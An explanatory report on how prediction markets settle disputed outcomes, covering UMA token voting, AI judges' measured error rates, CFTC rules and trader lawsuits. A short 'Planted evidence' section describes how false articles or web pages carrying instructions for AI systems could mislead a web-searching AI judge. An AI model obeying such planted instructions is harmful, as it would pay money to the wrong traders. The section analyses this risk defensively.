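In May 2026 The Wall Street Journal used blockchain records to test the claim on Polymarket's website that UMA's token holders are "an impartial arbiter". As Chepkova reports, the newspaper directly linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter held a direct stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

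Bloomberg reached a similar result using a different method. According to BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds*, Bloomberg examined more than 6,400 addresses that had voted over three years and found that nine wallets accounted for about half of the votes. One person can control several wallets, so the true concentration could be greater.

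The one-in-five figure is a minimum, because a voter can trade from an unconnected wallet. But it counts a tiny voter with a tiny position the same as a large holder with $1 million at stake, and an interested voter may still vote correctly. Showing that conflicts change results would require knowing how often the outcome would have flipped without the interested votes. An earlier DL News analysis, which comes closer to testing motive, found that prominent members of a Polymarket trading chat had won thousands of dollars in disputed markets and rarely lost money there. Either manipulation or skill at reading the rules could explain that pattern. One of those members, among the ten biggest winners in seven disputed markets, denied any wrongdoing.

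A Polymarket question in March 2026, on whether Trump and the Chinese president Xi Jinping had spoken, shows how a large voter can move a market before the vote is over. On March 29 the price of Yes rose as high as 96.5% without any new report that they had spoken. Barron's attributes the rise to a voter with roughly 10% of the vote, who had announced a Yes vote on Discord. Two UMA voters also had positions in the market. Encryption hides the votes, but a large voter can still announce one, and after that the others are no longer deciding independently.

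### The case for the token vote

Polymarket says the problem is rare. A spokeswoman said that 0.2% of contracts go to a UMA vote and described the system as transparent, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. Shepstone puts the share at about 1.5%. The figures may differ partly because counting up-or-down markets, which never go to UMA, lowers the percentage.

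Even if 0.2% is right, disputed markets account for a much larger share of the money. In April 2026, UMA's voters settled 230 contracts, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. The 230 contracts had more than $1 billion in trading volume, an average of over $4 million each. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts 435,672 markets settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, with $54.4 billion wagered, or about $125,000 each on average. The periods differ, but disputes clearly cluster in the big markets, where traders have the most to gain from a challenge.

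According to UMA's documentation, corrupting a vote would cost more than anyone could make from it. Shepstone puts the value of all UMA tokens in circulation at about $44 million in February 2026, against roughly $330 million held on Polymarket, and so estimates that control would cost $22 million. This is a rough estimate because the rule requires 65% of staked tokens, a buyer on that scale would drive up the price, and no single vote controls all of Polymarket's money. However, a holder who already has a large stake doesn't need to buy any tokens and can take a position in a market where the vote looks close.

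UMA.rocks, a group in the UMA community, removed a voter known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting while holding positions, and defended the practice by telling the Journal that the only alternative was voters who know nothing about the question. Traders do study the rules and the facts more closely than most outsiders, but they could present their evidence through UMA's existing channels without also having a vote.

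### Changes since the summer of 2026

Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the dispute process "messy" in March 2026 and promised fixes. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation. The same month, OpenZeppelin reviewed a new contract that links UMA to the second version of Polymarket's system. UMA's team opens each request for an answer and sets the bond and the challenge period, so it could require a bond above $750 when more money is at stake. Only an approved resolver can make an answer final, and the contract permanently records changes to a market's rules.

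The new design also lets a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator resolve a market directly. OpenZeppelin assumed that everyone with such powers would act honestly, and noted that nothing in the code limits how long a market can stay unresolved. If the resolver fails to act, traders' money stays locked. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* reports that some earlier markets also had an emergency power of this kind. In a market with such a power, Polymarket cannot say that only the token holders could have prevented a wrong payment.

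Polymarket now also lists a component that accepts final results from several reporting modules, which should make it easier to replace UMA. In the spring, The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token* reported that a planned Polymarket token might take over dispute voting. The conflict of interest would remain if the new token's holders could still bet on the questions they decide. According to PolymarketGuide, the company's own staff resolve markets on its separate US exchange, as Kalshi's staff do on Kalshi.

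## How often do AI judges settle markets wrongly?

A platform can let an AI judge, a language model whose answer resolves the contract, decide outcomes instead of its staff or token holders. In published tests, such models wrongly answered fewer than 1% of sports questions and about 40% of questions about companies. One venue, Gensyn's Delphi, already pays traders based on AI judges' answers. UMA has built an AI system that answers Polymarket's questions, but as of its last published account, in July 2025, it had not let the system settle any markets.

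### Delphi

Gensyn launched Delphi in April 2026, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). Users write the questions on Delphi, and a market's creator earns 1.5% of its trading volume when it settles. According to Gensyn's *Create a Market*, the creator also chooses the AI model that judges the market, names the data sources and writes the settlement prompt, the instructions the model follows. Traders can read all of this before they buy.

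Some of the models run in the cloud and can search the web. Gensyn's *Settling a Market* describes the trial version, in which the creator runs the prompt through the model, pastes the reply into a form and selects the winning outcome by hand. Gensyn acknowledges that repeating such a run is not guaranteed to give the same result. A creator who disliked the first reply could therefore ask again and submit the second, and traders would have no way to tell. The creator also has money at stake, because whoever opens a market provides its starting funds and holds a position in it.

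Other models run inside Gensyn software that makes runs repeatable. They have no internet access, so the creator looks up the data and adds it to the prompt. The software then issues a receipt containing the model's name, the full prompt and a hash (a short code computed from the run). Anyone can repeat the run on their own machine and compare the hashes. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* gives the example of a market on whether oil will pass $120. The creator finds a price of $107, the model answers No, and the receipt proves that the model gave that answer to that price. If the creator had typed $127 by mistake, the receipt would have verified the wrong answer, Yes, in the same way.

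A Delphi market creator who does not settle within 24 hours of the close loses the starting funds, and traders get refunds. Once the creator settles, winners can claim their money. The published steps include no time for objections, and Gensyn says in *Building Delphi* that it can moderate what appears in its app but cannot rewrite a market after launch. A wrong outcome is therefore probably final as soon as the creator confirms it, with nothing like UMA's two-hour window or Kalshi's review committee.

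Gensyn says its trial network showed that a vague prompt is the easiest way to get a wrong settlement. It now gives market creators templates for six subjects, including sports and politics, with places for definitions, sources and edge cases. The company doesn't name any market that went wrong, and there seems to be no published account of a wrong settlement since the launch. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because Delphi is young and traders have no formal way to object. A venue without a procedure for contesting settlements will have few contested ones, however many are wrong. So the suggestion by the crypto broker FalconX, in *Innovations in Prediction Markets*, that AI judges could reduce or eliminate contested settlements is also weak evidence that they are accurate.

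### UMA's Truth Bot

UMA started its Optimistic Truth Bot in March 2025. The bot follows live Polymarket questions and posts recommended answers on X, while humans still make the actual proposals. According to UMA (2025), the bot first sorts the questions. For prices and sports results, it writes a short program that fetches the number directly from an exchange or a sports data service. For open-ended questions, it uses the AI search service Perplexity. Finally, a component called the overseer checks the answer and can send it back with a hint about what was wrong. After four failed attempts, the bot answers "too early", waits five minutes and tries again.

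In June 2025, UMA reported that a new AI bot was right on about 78% of more than 3,000 markets. An earlier prototype had been right about 60% of the time, according to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025). Excluding markets that ended in "too early" or an even split, the new bot was right 95% of the time. Its accuracy was 99.3% on sports and asset prices, and 72% on markets about whether or how often someone would say a particular word. For those markets, the bot must find the right recording and a decent transcript before it can count anything.

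Two features of the design make these scores hard to interpret. The bot starts only after a person has proposed an answer, which is a good sign that an answer exists. The overseer rejects any answer when Polymarket's price implies a probability of 85% or more for the opposite answer, so the scores partly measure how well traders already knew the result. Prices can also mislead. When Yes reached 96.5% in the dispute over whether Trump and Xi had spoken, a bot following this rule would have rejected No regardless of the evidence.

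UMA compares the bot with its human proposers, whose answers went undisputed 98.2% of the time. Because most disputes concern timing, UMA estimates that only 0.4% of proposals face a real challenge to their accuracy. But that figure counts objections, while the bot's 78% is based on comparing its answers with the final outcome. The gap between people and the bot is therefore smaller than it looks, by an unknown amount.

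### What agreement with a platform measures

Most tests score a model by whether it reproduces the platform's own resolution. Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025) did this for Chainlink in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, using 1,660 Polymarket outcomes from markets with more than $100,000 in trading volume. Their system rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected full web pages and had OpenAI's GPT-4o extract the answer. It matched Polymarket 89.3% of the time, leaving about 178 mismatches. The match rate was 99.7% for sports, 85.0% for cryptocurrency and 84.3% for politics.

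Most of the difficulty came from questions about time. For example, to decide whether Elon Musk tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, a model has to count his tweets over a month, and news articles rarely give the total. Kota points out that the overall score may be too high, because heavily traded markets also get heavy news coverage and the test did not exclude events that might have been in GPT-4o's training data.

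Wen and colleagues ran a harder test, on 259 disputed Polymarket markets. They asked five models to resolve each market three times, using only information from before UMA's decision, and counted each model's majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA in 232 markets (89.58%), Qwen Max in 231, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 228, GPT-4o in 203, and a version of GPT-4o built for search in 185. GPT-4o gave the same answer on all three runs in 64% of markets, compared with about 96% for Qwen Max and Claude. This inconsistency matters on a venue like Delphi, where the creator can run a cloud model more than once.

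This method scores a model by whether it matches UMA's vote, and the vote can be wrong. A model that answered No in the Ukraine minerals market would have been right but marked wrong. Suppose UMA's voters were wrong in 13 of the 259 markets, about 5%. DeepSeek disagreed with the voters in 27 markets. If those 27 include all 13 of the voters' errors, DeepSeek was right in those 13 markets and made only 14 errors. If it instead repeated all 13 errors, it was also wrong in the 27 markets where it disagreed, for a total of 40. Under this assumption, its score of 89.58% would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere between 5% and 15%. In general, on Yes-or-No questions, if the model disagrees with the vote in a share d of markets and the vote is wrong in a share w, the model's error rate lies between |d − w| and d + w.

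Wen and colleagues also did not compare the models with the market price just before the vote, which might have matched UMA nearly as often as the models did. They told the models to use only earlier information, but a model can fail to follow that instruction. Kota's search engine, by contrast, filtered results by date.

### A test against a human expert

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, avoided part of this problem by having a person check the answers. Their company, FutureSearch, used AI agents to write and resolve 1,499 questions about politics, business and other news. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, a fourth agent running Claude Opus 4.5 also gave an opinion.

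An expert forecaster then carefully resolved 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors. In two, the agents had confused Yes and No. The other two should have been cancelled because the named source had never published the data. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

The Gemini agents on their own would have cancelled none of the 1,499 questions. Bosse and colleagues explain that the model tends to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the rules allow that source. This would be a serious fault in a financial contract. Kalshi's terms name the sources that count, so a judge that relies on another one can break the contract's terms even when it gets the fact right. A judge that never cancels will also pay one side in full when the terms call for an even split or the last traded price.

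These questions were easier than the ones on a real market. Other agents had already discarded nearly nine out of ten draft questions, including any they did not rate "very certainly" resolvable. The judging agents answered at least two weeks after the events, while Kalshi often settles within hours. Nobody had money on the answers, so nobody was trying to mislead the judge.

### Why three models are little better than one

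Combining several AI judges should reduce errors, as combining several price sources does. If three models are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 91% of the time, and all three will be wrong on only 0.6% of questions.

Kota tested this on 1,189 questions from Kalshi markets that closed in May 2025 or later. DeepSeek V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 and a small OpenAI model each received the same sources, up to ten per question from one search engine. (Kota calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables.) DeepSeek, the best single model, matched Kalshi's resolution on 82.42% of questions. A majority vote matched on 82.93%, and a vote weighted by each model's stated confidence matched on 83.43%, only 12 more questions than DeepSeek alone.

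The models often made the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. All three were wrong on 114 of the 1,189 questions, compared with about 7 expected if their errors had been independent.

In Kota's examples, the models made the same mistake because the search results didn't contain the answer. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but the search returned ten articles that never mentioned him as a host, and all three models answered No. Another asked whether the S&P 500 stock index would rise above 6,699.99 by the end of 2025. It did, but every source was a forecast from 2023 or 2024, and the models again answered No because a forecast does not prove that something happened.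 Both answers were reasonable on the evidence supplied, and on Delphi, a receipt would have certified both runs as correct.

Better searching would have fixed these cases more easily than a better model would. Kota's weighted vote was right on only 66% of cryptocurrency questions, many of which depend on the price at a specific moment. UMA's bot, which fetches such numbers directly, scored 99.3% on sports and asset prices, though checking its answers against the market price helped.

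Kota gives four examples of errors outside the debate, and in each one the models answered No when the right answer was Yes. Four examples are too few to prove a pattern, but a judge that treats missing evidence as a No will tend to favour No holders, and traders who notice can profit from it. Kota's models could only answer Yes or No, and Kota suggests letting them decline to answer.

### Did debate make the judges worse?

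Kota also had the models read each other's reasoning and reconsider their answers. After this debate they were right only 76.11% of the time, which Kota attributes to confident but wrong models persuading correct ones.

Kota's counts don't support that explanation for most of the drop. The models changed only 88 answers after reading each other's, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Even if every bad change had tipped a majority and no good change had, the debate would have lost 45 questions, yet it did 81 questions worse than the simple majority vote. The first-round answers in the debate were already weaker. When all three models agreed in that round, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% without debate. Kota wrote separate prompts for the debate, and these may account for much of the difference. It is safer to conclude that debate did not help, and that changing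 the instructions can move the error rate by several points.

### Letting the model settle only the easy questions

Disagreement between models is a useful warning even if taking a majority vote adds little accuracy. When Kota's three models agreed, they were right 88.34% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.82% of the time. Unanimous answers with above-median confidence were right 97.87% of the time, compared with 75.42% for the other unanimous answers. A platform could therefore settle markets automatically when the models agree and send the rest to people.

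| What the models settle | Questions settled | Wrong | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, by weighted vote | 1,189 | 197 | 0 |
| Unanimous answers | 978 | 114 | 211 |
| Unanimous and confident answers | 563 | 12 | 626 |

The strictest rule cuts the errors from 197 to 12 but leaves more than half of the questions to people. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, and at that pace the 626 remaining questions would take about 136 hours. Letting the models settle the less confident unanimous answers would save people 415 questions but add 102 errors, so about one in four of those payments would be wrong. People make mistakes too, so the total number of errors under any of these rules would be higher than the table's count.

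The 12 errors probably understate how often the models would be wrong on new questions, because Kota set the cutoff between confident and unconfident answers at the median for these same questions and did not test it on others. With so few errors, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. The 1,189 questions come from 703 markets, so one misunderstanding can produce several errors. Even 2% is a lot when every error pays out the whole pot. If the models settled 1,000 markets of $100,000 each at that rate, about $2.1 million would go to the wrong side.

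A platform would find it hard to pick out the difficult questions before the evidence is in and the AI judges have answered, so the decision to involve people has to wait until then. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which predicted disputes best among the models Wen and colleagues tested, flagged only 34% of the markets that were later disputed.

### Newer models

The newest models in any of these tests, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025. No published test seems to cover an AI judge built on a model from the second half of 2026. Today's error rates are probably lower, at least for errors caused by misreading evidence. In Wen and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost ten percentage points higher than GPT-4o, a model more than a year older, on the same markets.

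Newer models should also search better, which would have helped with the Glen Powell question. They can do less when the named source publishes nothing, as happened with 3 of the 100 questions that Bosse and colleagues' expert checked, or when careful readers would disagree about the wording, as with Zelensky's suit. In disputes over wording, an accuracy score mostly measures how often the model reads a contract as the platform does.

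### Planted evidence

None of these tests included anyone trying to deceive the judge, a gap that Kota acknowledges. All three of Kota's models read the same search results, so one convincing false article could mislead all of them, and the answer might then be accepted as unanimous and confident. If it fooled only two, the split would send the question to a person. Web pages can also contain instructions meant for AI systems, and a judge that searches the open web is exposed to them.

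a16z crypto, the venture capital firm that backs Gensyn, argued in January 2026 that AI judges strongly resist manipulation. A model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, cannot change after the market opens, so an attacker would have to corrupt the model's sources or its training data, which the firm considers costly and uncertain compared with bribing an oracle. That is plausible for a national election, which hundreds of outlets report. It is much less so for a contract that depends on one source, such as the Paris temperature market with its single airport sensor.

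An average error rate is a poor measure of the risk of manipulation, because an attacker picks the market. The best targets have a lot of money at stake, few sources and a losing side trading at a few cents. On Delphi, anyone can read the model's name, the data sources and the prompt while trading is open. This lets traders look for flaws before they buy, but it also lets an attacker test false evidence on the same model before planting any.

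## What does the CFTC require of exchanges when they settle?

The CFTC regulates how a licensed exchange writes its contracts, chooses its sources and handles complaints. It does not specify who or what must decide an outcome, so an exchange could in principle rely on its staff, a vote or an AI judge. The CFTC's rules apply to Kalshi and to Polymarket's separate US exchange, but not to Polymarket's offshore venue, where UMA's voters settled the Ukraine minerals and Zelensky markets.

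### Listing a contract without approval

Before 2000, an exchange had to show the CFTC that a new futures contract was not contrary to the public interest and wait for approval. Congress dropped that requirement, and exchanges now usually certify their own contracts, though they may still ask for approval. Under the CFTC's Rule 40.2, the exchange files the contract's terms, a short analysis of how it complies with the law, and a certification that it does. The CFTC must receive the filing by the start of the business day before listing.

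The CFTC has limited power to stop a contract at that stage. It can suspend a certification while it pursues the exchange for a false filing or considers ordering a change to the terms. It can also review event contracts on certain sensitive subjects for up to 90 days, but it can only ask the exchange to halt trading during the review. In January 2025 it began reviewing two sports contracts, and the exchange refused to suspend them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The CFTC never barred the contracts. Traders may therefore be the first people outside the exchange to read a badly worded contract closely.

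### The duties that bear on settlement

The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US statute on derivatives, sets 23 core principles for designated contract markets. Part 38 of the CFTC's regulations explains them. An exchange has reasonable discretion over how it complies unless a rule specifies how.

Core Principle 3 allows an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Appendix C to Part 38 explains how to show this for cash-settled contracts. The exchange should consider whether the settlement price is reliable, public and timely, and whether anyone could profit by influencing the data behind it. Appendix C warns against prices that rest on very few transactions or sources. If an outside company calculates the price, the exchange should check that company's safeguards, such as a ban on trading by the company's employees. The calculation should also limit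 the effect of unrepresentative data, as Kalshi's does by discarding the highest and lowest cryptocurrency readings.

The CFTC wrote Appendix C with prices in mind, and it is harder to apply to questions such as whether a singer performed. It does not mention AI judges. An exchange that used one would presumably have to treat the model's supplier like the outside company in Appendix C, and check who could alter the model, the prompt or the search results. A contract that depended on one unguarded sensor, as the Paris temperature market did, would be hard to defend. But Core Principle 3 tests a contract's design, and a well-designed contract can still be resolved wrongly.

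Core Principle 2 comes closest to a duty to settle correctly. It requires an exchange to enforce its own rules, including the terms of its contracts. If the terms plainly call for Yes and the exchange pays No, it has not enforced them. The principle is weaker where the exchange has given itself discretion. For example, Kalshi's terms let it set a "last fair price" if an artist dies. A trader who disputed that price would have to show that Kalshi misused its discretion, not merely that another price was fairer.

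Core Principle 6 requires exchanges to have emergency powers, which they exercise in consultation or cooperation with the CFTC. Under CFTC guidance, these should include the power to suspend trading, fix a settlement price and alter a contract's settlement terms. An exchange that discovers a corrupted source before payment could therefore freeze the market. It must tell the CFTC beforehand if practicable, and otherwise within 24 hours. The definition of an emergency covers attempted manipulation and serious threats to orderly trading, so one misread news report would not obviously qualify.

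Core Principle 14 requires an exchange to provide "alternative dispute resolution as appropriate" for its market participants. In its guidance, the CFTC describes a procedure with an impartial decision-maker, a chance to be heard and a prompt written award, and says customers should be free to choose whether to use it. That is more than the email support Kalshi offers. However, what counts as "appropriate" is open to argument, and the guidance mainly suits a customer's dispute with a broker or another member. It does not clearly require an exchange to let an outsider overrule its own resolution.

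Core Principle 16 requires an exchange to minimise conflicts of interest in its decisions and have a process for resolving them. A licensed exchange would find it difficult to comply if it settled markets by a vote like UMA's, in which voters may bet on the markets they decide. The principle would also apply to an employee who resolved a market while holding shares in it.

Part 40 governs changes to a contract during trading. The CFTC's definition of a rule includes a contract's terms and any "interpretation" the exchange issues, so a substantive clarification of an open market probably counts as a rule change. The exchange must normally certify such a change 10 business days before it takes effect, and the CFTC can extend the wait by 90 days if the change raises novel or complex issues. Futures on wheat and other listed farm products have stronger protection, because an exchange needs the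 CFTC's prior approval to make a material change to a contract while traders hold positions in it. Congress gave event contracts no equivalent protection, even though adding a few words to a contract can decide which side receives all the money.

### What the CFTC did in 2026

In March 2026 the CFTC asked the public how its rules should apply to prediction markets. The request covered dispute resolution among other core principles, according to PolicyRisk's *CFTC Seeks Ideas on Regulating Bets in Prediction Markets Nationwide* (2026), and drew more than 3,500 comments. The law firm Katten (2026) describes an advisory, issued shortly before the request, on contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation. The advisory is therefore relevant to the choice of settlement sources, but it only explains existing duties. The CFTC does not seem to have proposed a rule on payout disputes since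 then.

The CFTC's June proposal mainly concerns which contracts exchanges may list. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, the CFTC may block an event contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. The existing Rule 40.11 bans contracts on those subjects outright. The proposal would replace the ban with a review of each contract, in which settlement would be one factor and no single factor would be decisive. WilmerHale's *10 Takeaways from the CFTC Event Contracts Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) explains that resolution criteria would have to be "clear, objective, and publicly verifiable", and that the CFTC would consider whether the exchange's dispute-resolution system could handle the contract.

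This review would miss many of the contracts that have caused trouble. The proposal defines gaming as a recreational or entertaining activity that is governed by rules and has measurable outcomes depending on luck, skill or athletic ability. That definition covers a football match but not the Academy Awards. A halftime show has no rules of play, so the Cardi B contract would probably have fallen outside the review, as would contracts on the Oscars' television audience or on whether a president wears a suit. The only checks on the wording of such contracts are the core principles and the exchange's own certification.

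The proposal could also make some contract wording more complicated. If a contract could pay out because of war, terrorism or assassination, the CFTC would treat it as involving that subject, even if it could also pay out for other reasons. For example, a contract on whether a president will leave office could pay out after an assassination. An exchange would have reason to write an exception for that case, which would give traders another clause to dispute.

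On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a final version. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that the final version keeps the review of individual contracts and takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so February 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the old Rule 40.11 remains in force, though the CFTC has not been applying it to sports contracts.

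A day earlier, the CFTC proposed new protections for retail traders. The measures Gayed lists include limits on advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses and the use of credit cards. They concern how exchanges and brokers attract customers, and none would give traders a new way to contest a payout. In November the CFTC also finalized a rule on how exchanges report data about fully cash-backed event contracts, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026).

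### Has the CFTC acted on a wrong settlement?

The CFTC seems to have brought no public enforcement case that accuses an exchange of resolving an event contract wrongly, and none about an AI judge. It fined Polymarket $1.4 million in 2022 on a charge of offering event contracts without registering. In February 2026 the CFTC's enforcement staff issued an advisory on prediction markets after an exchange had brought and closed two insider-trading cases against its own members, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

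In December 2024, CFTC staff issued general guidance on AI, advising exchanges, clearing houses and brokers that their existing duties still apply when they use AI, whether they build it or buy it. The advisory created no new requirements and set no standard of accuracy. An exchange with an AI judge could not excuse a breach of Core Principle 2 by blaming the model, but nobody has tested how many wrong answers would amount to a breach.

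### What a wrongly paid trader can ask for

Anyone can send the CFTC a complaint, as the Yes holder in the Cardi B market did. The CFTC may investigate and can ask a court to order restitution in an enforcement case. But it chooses which cases to bring, does not act as an individual's lawyer, and has no procedure for reversing an exchange's decision on a single market. Any fine it collects from the exchange goes to the US Treasury. Many traders could also have complaints. Gayed, citing the text of the final rule, reports that 1.55 million customer accounts traded sports event contracts in December 2025.

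The CFTC has a reparations programme that can order payment to individual customers. A customer has two years to file, and the filing fee ranges from $50 to $250 depending on the procedure. The programme covers violations of the Commodity Exchange Act or CFTC rules by people and firms registered with the CFTC, such as brokers and trading advisers. It does not cover claims that an exchange failed to enforce its own rules, which Congress left to private lawsuits. A customer who reached Kalshi through Robinhood could use the programme if the broker had misdescribed the contract, but would have little to claim for if the broker had described it accurately and passed on a wrong resolution by Kalshi.

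Nevada's procedure is much closer to what a wronged trader would want. When a customer and a licensed casino or sportsbook cannot resolve a dispute over winnings of at least $500, the business must immediately notify the Nevada Gaming Control Board. For smaller sums, it must tell the customer about the right to an investigation. An agent of the board examines the evidence and decides whether the business should pay. Either side can then ask for a hearing and go on to state court.

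| Route | Who decides | Against whom | Can it order payment for a wrong resolution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange's own review | The exchange | The exchange | Only if the exchange agrees |
| CFTC complaint | CFTC staff | Any firm under its rules | No, though an enforcement case may lead to restitution |
| CFTC reparations | A CFTC official | Registered brokers and advisers | Not from the exchange |
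| Nevada gaming dispute | The Gaming Control Board | Licensed casinos and sportsbooks | Yes |

Nevada's method would need some adjustment for an exchange because an exchange, unlike a sportsbook, does not owe the losing side anything just for settling wrongly. The regulator would have to decide whether the exchange pays only when it was at fault or must guarantee correct results. The procedure also does not help customers whose only complaint is that the rules were badly drafted, because the agent still has to apply the betting rules they accepted.

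Some countries use independent adjudicators for customer disputes. The British Gambling Commission requires licensed bookmakers to offer customers free access to an outside dispute service, and does not decide individual payout disputes itself. A US exchange could adopt the same arrangement under Core Principle 14 without waiting for a new rule.

### Whether state gambling law applies

A trader in Nevada can use that state's procedure only if event contracts count as gambling there, and federal courts disagree on whether they do. In April 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey and neighbouring states, held that Kalshi's sports contracts are probably swaps, a class of derivative that the CFTC alone regulates on a licensed exchange. In August the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada and other western states, held that they are probably sports bets, so Nevada may apply its gambling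 law. Both courts were ruling on temporary orders, not the final merits. If the Third Circuit's view prevails, a wronged trader keeps the federal protections described above but cannot turn to a state gaming regulator. Under the Ninth Circuit's view, a trader on a state-licensed platform could get a Nevada-style ruling. But no prediction market held a state gaming licence when Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts* (2026) appeared, and an unlicensed contract may be unenforceable, so winners could be unable to collect and losers could demand their stakes back. The change would also cover only sports, since Manatt notes that the Ninth Circuit treated contracts on weather or interest rates as ordinary swaps.

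New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on September 2 to review the Third Circuit's ruling. Later that month, the Ninth Circuit's ruling was on hold while its judges considered rehearing the case (Tupikova, 2026, *Kalshi's En Banc Petition Freezes the Ninth Circuit Ruling for Football Season*). Garman, in *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions*, counts three petitions before the Supreme Court, one of which would not let the court decide whether the Commodity Exchange Act expressly overrides state law. In October, Ohio, 38 other states and the National Football League urged the court to take New Jersey's case. The court does not appear to have said yet whether it will.

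The Ninth Circuit relied partly on the ban on gaming contracts in the old Rule 40.11, which the CFTC's December rule replaces. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the CFTC also proposed in October to include event contracts in its definition of a swap. That would strengthen the exchanges' position, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading.

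## Can a trader sue the platform over a wrong settlement?

Since the CFTC does not reverse individual settlements, a trader may have to go to court to get the money. The main grounds are breach of contract, the duty of good faith, consumer protection law and, against a licensed exchange, section 22(b) of the Commodity Exchange Act. No US court seems to have ordered a platform to pay on any of these grounds for resolving an event contract wrongly. Two lawsuits filed in 2026 could produce the first rulings.

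### What the platforms promise

Kalshi decides outcomes itself, and so does Polymarket's US exchange, which QCX operates. On Polymarket's offshore venue, UMA's voters make the final decision on disputed outcomes, subject to Polymarket's clarifications.

Brokers that only pass trades on to an exchange promise less. Underdog, a fantasy sports company, sends its customers' trades to Kalshi or to Crypto.com's exchange. According to Underdog's *Settlement Issues & Disputes*, it will check a complaint against the official rules but cannot reverse an outcome, and it credits customers only if the exchange amends the settlement. Kalshi disregards corrections to sports statistics made 24 hours or more after a game. A customer with a claim against the broker would therefore usually need to show that the broker itself was at fault.

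Courts generally enforce clauses that make one person's decision final, except where that person acted dishonestly. In *Kihlberg v. United States* (1878), a contractor hauled army supplies for a price that depended on distances fixed by an army quartermaster. The contractor thought the distances too short, but the Supreme Court upheld them because it found no fraud and no mistake gross enough to imply bad faith. The quartermaster worked for the other party to the contract, as Kalshi's staff do, but that alone did not invalidate his decision.

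Trading platforms also commonly limit their liability in their terms. New York courts refuse to apply such limits to gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and in California a company cannot exempt itself from liability for fraud or wilful injury. These limits can therefore defeat a trader's claim over an honest mistake, but they do not protect a platform that acted dishonestly.

An arbitration clause sends a dispute to a private arbitrator whose decision courts rarely review. It often bars class actions too, and US courts usually enforce that bar. Shepstone reports that Polymarket, like Kalshi, offers traders no formal arbitration over a settlement. Brokers have tried to rely on arbitration clauses, with mixed prospects. *Robinhood Loses Bid to Arbitrate Sports Event Contract Suit* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that on November 25 a US judge held that Robinhood's clause did not cover claims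 over sports event contracts, without deciding the merits of those claims. CFTC rules also forbid futures brokers from requiring retail customers to accept arbitration as a condition of service.

### The Strategy bitcoin market

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is a software company with large bitcoin holdings. Polymarket listed markets on whether it would sell any of them by various dates. The lawsuit concerns the market with a deadline of 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on May 31, 2026. That market would resolve to Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by then, according to the rule quoted in Cross's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*.

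On June 1, Strategy disclosed in a securities filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31. The price of Yes rose to 81% within hours. Polymarket then posted "additional context" on the market's page, saying that no information had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe and that later confirmation did not qualify. The price of Yes collapsed, and the market resolved to No after about $175 million in trading. The versions with deadlines of June 30 and December 31 resolved to Yes.

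William Wood and Thomas Bush, who held Yes shares, sued in New York state court on July 3. According to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026), the defendants are two companies that do business as Polymarket, its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, and its marketing chief, Matthew Modabber. The traders allege breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, deceptive practices and false advertising. As an alternative to the contract claim, they allege unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants kept money they had no right to. They want $1 for each share, restitution, extra damages under New York's consumer statutes and an injunction.

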